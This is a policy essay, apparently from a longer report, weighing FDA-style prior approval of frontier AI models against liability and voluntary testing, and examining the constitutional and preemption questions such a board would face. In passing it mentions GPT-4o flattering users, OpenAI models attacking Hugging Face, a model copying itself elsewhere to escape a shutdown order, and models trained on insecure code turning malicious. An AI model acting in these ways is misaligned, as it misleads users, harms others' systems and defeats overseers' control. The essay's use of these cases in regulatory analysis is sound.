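Downing, Ross and colleagues followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years, mainly to learn how often safety problems appear after approval. They found that 71 of the drugs had at least one later safety event. These drugs had 123 events in all, according to Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*. These were 61 new boxed warnings (the strongest kind), 59 FDA safety communications and 3 withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first safety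 event was 4.2 years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 new drugs have safety issues after FDA approval*.

Small trials explain much of this. The Hospitalist reports that most of the main trials behind approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Such trials are likely to miss side effects that are rare or slow to develop.

A third of the 222 drugs had a safety event after approval, but only three, or about 1.4 percent, left the market. Most of the other events were warnings that helped doctors use a drug more safely. The share was higher among cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 36 of 52, after a median of 2.2 years. That count includes less serious additions to the label, so the two shares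 are not comparable.

Even an experienced regulator with data from human trials therefore leaves a lot to discover after approval. An AI model's common faults should appear sooner than a drug's, because millions of people can use a new model in its first week. OpenAI noticed the flattery in GPT-4o within days. Monitoring can deal with faults like that one but not with a release that quickly leads to a catastrophe, so a board should concentrate its pre-release reviews on harms that could happen all at once.

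None of this research can count the bad drugs that companies never submitted because they expected the FDA to reject them, so some of the benefit of approval also goes uncounted.

### How strict the standard should be

Drug trials usually allow a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that does not work. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked whether that figure should be the same for every disease. They looked for the trial size and the error rate that would minimise the expected cost to patients. Leaving out the costs during the trial itself, the expected cost is

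*½ × α × C₁ + ½ × β × C₂*

Here *α* is the chance of approving a drug that does not work, *β* is the chance of rejecting one that does, and *C₁* and *C₂* are the costs of those mistakes. The factors of ½ come from assuming that a new drug is as likely to work as not. Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated the costs from American data on death and disability, including the harm done by medical treatment.

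For pancreatic cancer, the best value of *α* was 27.9 percent. Patients with this disease usually die soon without an effective treatment, so trying a useless drug harms them less than missing a good one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly and has better treatments, the best value was 1.2 percent, stricter than the usual standard. It was 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.3 percent for diabetes. By this analysis, the FDA is too cautious about some diseases and not cautious enough about others. A version of the analysis later appeared in an economics journal as *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019).

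An AI board could use the same reasoning to require little evidence about a model that resembles those already on the market and a great deal about one that may help people make pathogens. But it could not use the drug percentages, because nobody has comparable data on the harm from frontier models.

### Delayed benefits and cyber defence

Opponents of prior approval think its supporters count the people harmed by unsafe products but not those harmed by delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control, starts with beta blockers, a group of heart drugs. The FDA approved the first, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. According to the article, experts estimate that such delays cause thousands of deaths a year. AI can help doctors read scans and researchers find drugs,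 so delaying a model could slow progress throughout the economy. The article contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that AI models often last.

The 10 to 15 years run from first discovery to approval, and the FDA's own review takes less than a year of that. Most proposals for AI involve a wait of weeks or a few months. People could keep using the previous model in the meantime, whereas many heart patients in the 1960s had no good substitute for a beta blocker. But if developers replace a model after 14 months, a two-month review takes up a seventh of that time. The objection is therefore strong for routine upgrades like Model A, and weaker for a model with a serious chance of causing a disaster.

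Cyber defence is a harder case because a model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal attack them. Opponents of prior approval fear that the hospital would have to wait for the model while the criminal used another tool.

A board could answer this by giving defenders access during the review, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Out of Control itself considers early access for defenders reasonable. Companies can then use the delay to fix their software before attackers get the same tool. This works less well if attackers already have a similar model, or if access goes only to large companies. Volunteers maintain much of the software that everyone relies on, so a board should let them apply for access too.

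### China and open-weight models

When President Trump cancelled Biden's AI order in January 2025, he objected that its requirement to share test results risked losing the American lead to China. That concern applies more strongly to a rule that could stop a release.

Since 2023, China has required security assessments and registration before companies offer generative AI to the public, according to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), which opposes an American review. Chinese developers have remained competitive under those rules, so prior approval does not by itself ruin an AI industry.

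Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute in Florida, notes that China's system began as a light registration requirement, which regulators gradually used to demand political conformity. When a company needs government approval to earn revenue, the government can demand concessions. It might start by asking for protection against cyberattacks and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. A statute could reduce this danger by listing the only grounds for refusal and letting developers appeal, safeguards that the present arrangement lacks.

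How much prior approval reduces the American lead depends on whether the delay comes before training or before release. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of a Chinese rival and must wait a month for approval before each release. It can train its next model during the wait, so its lead in released models falls to five months and stays there. If it must instead wait a month before training each model, each wait may delay all its later work, and four waits could reduce its lead by four months. This is a good reason to avoid routine approval before training, unless the extra safety justifies losing much more of the lead.

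Open-weight models are a harder problem. A Chinese company can publish a model's weights without asking an American board, and American businesses can use that model while they wait for the board to approve a domestic one. The board could do little about copies that people run themselves. Mulligan describes something similar in medicine, where patients turn to treatments outside the FDA's control before it approves a drug. If users switch to a model with weaker safeguards, the review could make them less safe.

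No one has a complete answer to the problem that open-weight models pose for prior approval. The problem is small when the best open-weight models are far less capable than the model under review, and it grows as they catch up. Once a similar model is freely available, the board should usually allow the American model to be released.

### The burden on new companies

The drug industry became more concentrated after 1962. According to Grabowski and Vernon, 51 companies introduced at least one new drug from 1957 to 1961, but only 23 did from 1967 to 1971. The four most innovative companies' share of new-drug sales rose from 46 percent to 61 percent. The four largest companies by total sales doubled their share of new-drug sales to 49 percent, although their share of all drug sales stayed at about 26 percent. Rising development costs are the most likely main cause, though other changes in the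 industry may have contributed.

Lyons expects the same from AI licensing. When Sam Altman asked the Senate for licences in 2023, Lyons thinks he was sincere about safety, but notes that established companies often welcome rules that keep out competitors. The AI Now Institute, which is much friendlier to regulation, also calls the FDA a clear example of how regulatory hurdles hinder competition.

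A high threshold would protect most small companies. At the prices used earlier, training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so a review fee of $5 million would add less than 4 percent to the training cost. A start-up that builds a product on another company's approved model would usually pay nothing.

Waiting for approval would hurt a newcomer more than paying the fee. If a new company spends $30 million a month and has nothing on sale, a three-month review costs it $90 million before it earns anything. An established rival can keep selling its previous model while it waits. A board could review newcomers first and waive their fees, but it could not entirely remove the established company's advantage.

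Large companies can also launch abroad while they wait. Of the American-discovered drugs introduced in Britain from 1960 to 1962, about a tenth went on sale there first or never reached the United States. By 1972-74 the share was about two-thirds. An AI company could do this more easily because it would not have to build a foreign factory.

### Lawsuits instead of approval

Lyons would rely more on the courts. If a model injured someone, the victim could sue, and the prospect of paying damages would make developers careful. Over time the cases would show which designs and uses cause real injuries, and the industry could develop standards from those cases. No safe model would have to wait for a board's approval or be blocked by mistake.

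Liability works well for harm that is moderate and easy to trace, such as a medical chatbot giving the wrong dose. It works badly for a catastrophe because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose Model B's developer is worth $300 billion and the model has a 1 in 50 chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $40 billion, but the developer's expected payment is at most a fiftieth of $300 billion, or $6 billion, so it has a financial reason to consider only 15 percent of the harm. Congress could require insurance, which would give insurers their own reasons to check safety, but no insurer could cover $2 trillion.

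Victims would also have to prove that the model caused their injuries. The AI Now Institute considers this a significant barrier for AI, partly because it can be hard to tell where a system's components came from. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the developer's expected payment would fall to $3 billion.

Lawsuits are slow, too. In 2007, three years after withdrawing Vioxx, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits over the drug. Drug companies need approval and can still be sued, and Congress could apply both rules to AI, leaving everyday injuries to the courts and requiring approval only to prevent harms too large for any company to pay for.

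### Voluntary testing

Loesel prefers the existing system, in which developers let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have done this since 2024, and several other large developers agreed to do so in May 2026. Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier have suggested that developers share any model that has important new abilities a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. Officials could warn the developer about a danger but could not demand political concessions in return for approval.

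The break-even rule shows when voluntary testing could work better than compulsory review. Suppose voluntary testing of Model B takes half a month and catches as many flaws as the board would. The delay costs $1.5 billion, and the developer can ignore false alarms. If the developer always acts on real warnings, the net saving is $18.5 billion, compared with $12.5 billion under the two-month compulsory review. Voluntary testing saves more as long as developers act on more than 70 percent of real warnings. If the board could also finish in half a month, developers would have to act on about 93 percent of them for voluntary testing to save as much.

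Nobody has measured how often developers act on such warnings. An average could also mislead, because a company that ignores a serious test result may be careless in other ways and have a more dangerous model. Congress could keep the testing quick and let the board block a release only when the developer refuses to fix a serious problem. Most developers would then wait two weeks, and only those that disputed a bad result would face a longer delay.

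## Legal limits on the board's powers

A developer that lost a dispute with the board over a test result would probably sue. It could argue that blocking its model was censorship, that Congress had never given the board that power, or that the board had not given it a fair hearing. States could also sue if the law stopped them from enforcing their own AI rules. No court has settled any of these questions for a frontier model, so both sides would argue from cases about encryption software, power plants and wind farms.

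Mark and Scher (2025) examined how courts would treat a licensing system for AI models in *Governing AI R&D*. They support strict controls, so their warnings about what judges might reject are worth taking seriously.

### Whether a model is speech

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts almost always reject such orders. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in the majority wrote that the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and Mark and Scher treat this standard as the test. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

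Blocking a model is a prior restraint only if releasing the model counts as speech. The closest case concerns Snuffle, an encryption program by Daniel Bernstein, who needed an arms-export licence to publish it. In the 1990s, federal courts in California treated the program's source code, which programmers write and read, as speech. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, which machines run, and its ruling never became binding precedent.

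Mark and Scher therefore expect courts to protect training code, but probably not model weights. Engineers discuss training code with each other, whereas nobody can read trillions of numbers. A developer's best reply is that publishing weights is communication between people, because researchers publish them for other researchers to study and change, even though they need a computer to make sense of the weights.

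Mark and Scher expect courts to extend speech protection to text that a person uses a model to produce, partly because readers have rights as well as writers. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down limits on mailing foreign propaganda to Americans who might want to read it. Mark and Scher doubt that a model has speech rights of its own. Corporations have such rights because they consist of people, and a model does not. The law is still unsettled even for ordinary chatbots. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, hearing a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

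### Dangerous abilities and dangerous content

A court could assume that a model is speech and still uphold the board's order. The outcome would depend largely on whether the rule targeted what a model can do or what it says. A rule based on content must pass strict scrutiny, which requires that it serve a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than necessary. A content-neutral rule must pass only intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial connection to an important interest.

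In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that the code was partly speech, but found that the ban was aimed at what the program did. In January 2025 the Supreme Court took a similar approach to the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The justices assumed that free speech was at stake, but upheld the law because Congress was worried about China collecting Americans' data, a concern that did not depend on what users posted.

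A ban on releasing models that can break into protected networks without human help would target an ability. A court would probably strike down a ban on models that give misleading answers about elections, because that ban would target content. Biology is harder to classify because the dangerous ability takes the form of text, so a board that refuses a model for explaining how to make a pathogen is objecting to what the model says.

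Mark and Scher think such a refusal could survive even strict scrutiny. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups, even though the help was training in peaceful ways to settle disputes. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher are less confident about loss of control, which some judges might find too speculative. But they wrote before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, so the government now has a real incident to cite.

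Developers could respond that nobody can remove one ability from a model without affecting its other behavior. When researchers trained models to write insecure computer code, the models sometimes gave malicious answers in conversations unrelated to code. Training a model to avoid dangerous biology could likewise change how it discusses politics or medicine. The board would be in a stronger legal position if it measured only the dangerous ability and let the developer choose how to reduce it.

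Courts allow some licensing of speech. Mark and Scher list four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden of proof on the government. The fourth is a problem for the FDA model, which puts the burden on the company. If a court treated a model as speech and the board's standard as a rule about content, it might not let Congress put the burden on the developer. If the standard did not depend on content, the government could probably do so, but it would still need clear criteria.

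Congress could reduce this risk by splitting the burden. The developer would have to run the required tests and hand over the results, and the board could refuse any model whose developer had not done so. To block a model after the tests were complete, the board would have to show that they revealed a serious danger. The board would therefore have less power than the FDA, because a model with inconclusive results would go on sale.

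Mark and Scher also consider a plan to classify AI research, based on the 1946 law that made information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produced it. That would stop people from publishing ideas, so the government would have to meet the Pentagon Papers test for each paper it suppressed, which would be hard without evidence as strong as it had for the bomb. A board that regulated models but not research papers would avoid this objection.

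### Clear words from Congress

An agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and the Supreme Court has become stricter about how Congress must give them. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. The Court relied on this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), where the Environmental Protection Agency had wanted coal plants either to produce less electricity or to support wind, solar and gas. The statute required the agency to determine the "best system of emission reduction", and the Court found those words too unclear to justify restructuring the energy industry. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, the Court ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

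Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the authority to run an approval system for frontier models. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to make developers report test results, is a poor substitute. It lets the president direct scarce materials to national defence, but model weights are hardly scarce, because anyone with a copy can make another. The law is also meant to secure supplies, whereas an approval system would restrict them.

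The best argument for reading existing powers broadly is national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh pointed out in a 2025 case that the Supreme Court had never applied the major questions doctrine in that field. That argument might help a president defend a short emergency measure like the export order against Anthropic. It would be less persuasive for a permanent board that reviewed every American release, since most releases would have little to do with foreign policy.

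If Congress let the board block any model that posed an "unacceptable risk", that phrase would probably be constitutional. The Supreme Court requires only an "intelligible principle", and in 2001 it upheld an instruction to set air standards "requisite to protect the public health". But judges would decide which risks the phrase covered. A court would probably want much clearer wording before it let the board block a model because it might eliminate a million office jobs. The board would have a better case for blocking a model that could help design a pathogen, but the developer could still argue for years about whether a 1 percent chance was "unacceptable".

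Supporters of broad wording reply that Congress cannot list dangers nobody has thought of. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term. A statute could name the kinds of harm, let the board define by rule what is "unacceptable" for each, and state separately that the board may refuse, pause or recall a model.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, in the text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. A developer could hardly argue that the law didn't apply to an unreleased model on its servers. The bill's predecessor, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, was less clear. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, noted that auditors could find a developer's precautions inadequate under that draft, but it was unclear whether the developer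 would then have to improve them. Officials might have filled the gap by regulation, but Bullock doubted that courts would let them.

Even with clear authority, the board could take months to issue a rule or collect information from developers. The White House can take 90 days to review a major proposed rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90. These steps can take up to 240 days, plus the time needed to write the rule. Asking ten or more companies the same questions can require a separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, with steps that total 208 days before a final review of up to 60 more. Developers may replace the models that prompted a rule before the board can finish it.

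Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the board from most of these steps. The argument against an exemption is that public comment lets small companies and outside experts find mistakes, and this year's secret review framework shows what happens without it. Congress could keep the full process for the basic safety standard but let the board update its tests immediately and take comments afterwards. It should write that exception into the law, because courts don't always accept the existing one, which lets agencies skip comments for "good cause". A court accepted it in 2004 for security rules about pilots, but in 2022 a judge struck down the federal mask mandate for travellers partly because health officials had skipped comments.

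The board would also have to explain its decisions. Courts overturn an agency's action as arbitrary if the agency ignores important evidence or, as in *MetLife*, departs from its own guidance without acknowledging the change.

### Stopping a model before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking property without due process, which normally means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. The protection a developer gets depends partly on whether it already has permission to operate. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that a professor whose one-year contract had expired had no right to a hearing, because nothing entitled him to another year. A company waiting for its first approval would similarly have a weaker claim than one with a licence.

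Mark and Scher suggest licences that expire unless the developer renews them. That would make it easier to remove a dangerous model, but officials could also pressure a company by threatening not to renew its licence, without having to justify themselves at a hearing. A statute could prevent this by requiring officials to give written reasons when they refuse to renew.

To decide whether the board must hear a developer before acting against a model already in use, a court would weigh the developer's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's need for speed. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize spoiled food before holding a hearing. In 1971 it ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver was likely to be at fault. In 1979 it let Massachusetts immediately suspend the licences of drivers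 who refused a breath test. The board could probably act first if a model was attacking other computers, but it would have to hear the developer first if the problem was late paperwork.

The developer could argue most strongly that AI tests are new and often wrong, so a hearing might well change the result. The government would reply that a hearing is useless if the model has already copied itself elsewhere. The usual compromise is a short-term order followed by a quick hearing. The FRONTIER Act broadly follows this approach, though its orders would be easier to defend if the hearing officer came from outside the department. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no end date for its orders, so a long shutdown would be vulnerable in court.

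Secret evidence makes a fair hearing harder. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that Ralls should have had a chance to see and answer the unclassified evidence, though it had no right to see the classified evidence. A similar standard would have required the Commerce Department to give Anthropic more than a general warning about foreign military intelligence.

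An AI developer also has a practical reason to see the evidence, because it cannot fix a jailbreak without knowing which prompts caused it. The government may fear that those prompts, or the identity of the source that supplied them, will leak. Congress could require an unclassified summary, let lawyers and engineers with security clearances see the rest, and give the full file to the judge. Companies that do defence work already employ people with clearances, but a start-up might need help getting clearances for its staff.

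A developer could also complain that the board had treated it worse than a competitor. In 2000 the Supreme Court let a homeowner sue a village that wanted a 33-foot strip of land in return for connecting a water supply, when it had asked other owners for only 15 feet. Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws as Fable 5 suggests a similar complaint. Mark and Scher think such lawsuits would rarely succeed, because the board would need only a rational reason for treating the developers differently. The board should still run the same tests on similar models and record the results.

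The government must also pay for property it takes for public use. Mark and Scher note that this could apply to a developer that invested heavily in a model and then could not release it, but they leave the question open. The developer would argue that it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars relying on an approval the board later withdrew. The government would answer that it had only stopped a dangerous use of the model and had not taken it for itself. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation, so a developer would probably get nothing for a 45-day pause. It would have a stronger claim if a permanent recall made its model worthless.

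Congress could decide in advance whether to compensate developers for recalls. Federal pesticide law compensated manufacturers for stocks of products that the government had banned as hazardous, until Congress largely ended those payments in 1988. Paying developers for every recall would reward companies for building dangerous models and might make officials reluctant to act. A better rule would cover a developer's direct losses only if a court found that the board had no reasonable basis for its order.

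### Replacing state laws or setting a minimum

Under preemption, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject entirely. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99-1 to remove from a budget bill a proposed bar on state AI laws, originally meant to last ten years. Obernolte and Trahan proposed a narrower version in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft they released on June 4, 2026.

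The draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. It exempted general laws, such as those against fraud, and laws about how companies offer or use a model after deployment. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", since similar duties would continue under federal law and state attorneys general could still enforce them.

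Many state laws do not separate AI development from deployment. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) gives the example of a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public. Such a law would probably survive unless a company could comply only by changing how it trained the model. Bullock expected courts to look at what a law does in practice. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, the draft might have overridden some child-safety laws that never mention training.

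The sponsors narrowed the bar on state AI laws before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July, but removed its three-year limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that states would lose their powers immediately, while the federal system of private verifiers would take years to set up. According to Bureau of AI's post on emergency powers, Trahan's November revision would set a federal minimum instead. The SAFE AI Act outline released that month would also let states adopt stronger protections. Meanwhile, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws.

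| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 budget bill | Would have blocked most restrictions on AI | Ten years, later cut to five |
| June 2026 draft | Would have blocked laws specifically about developing models | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Would block new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | No end date |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Would override state AI laws, to an extent not yet published | Not published |
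| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 revision, as Bureau of AI describes it | Would set a federal minimum | Not applicable |

People who want a single national rule point out that a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If federal law required a 14-day wait before release, New York 30 days and California 60, the whole country would wait 60 days. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Obernolte wants to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Bullock supports strong safety rules but argues that Illinois has only a fraction of the federal government's capacity to run a complicated auditing programme.

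Opponents of a bar on state action point out that California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws while Congress has passed none, so a bar could leave the country with only what Congress agreed on in 2026. For this reason, Bullock thought the June draft would do more harm than good, even though he considered its federal safety rules the best yet proposed. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked Senate leaders for a "strong floor" that would let states go further. A federal minimum also provides some protection against a president who appoints weak regulators, since states could still act.

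FDA approval protects manufacturers from some state lawsuits but not others. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that patients generally could not sue under state law over the design of a medical device that the FDA had fully reviewed, because Congress had barred states from adding their own requirements for devices. The next year, it let a musician who had lost an arm after an injection sue the drug's maker over a label the FDA had approved, because Congress had not included a similar bar for prescription drugs. If Congress creates an AI board without saying whether the board's approval protects developers from lawsuits, courts will have to decide.

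A federal minimum fits the evidence on state and federal action better than replacing state rules does, but it needs an exception for emergencies. If the board ordered a model offline but let hospitals keep it for 30 days, and California ordered an immediate shutdown, a developer with servers in California could not obey California without cutting off hospitals in other states. The statute should make the board's emergency orders override conflicting state orders, while letting states set stricter rules for testing, reporting and audits. If Congress replaces the state rules instead, it could at least keep them in force until the federal ones are working.
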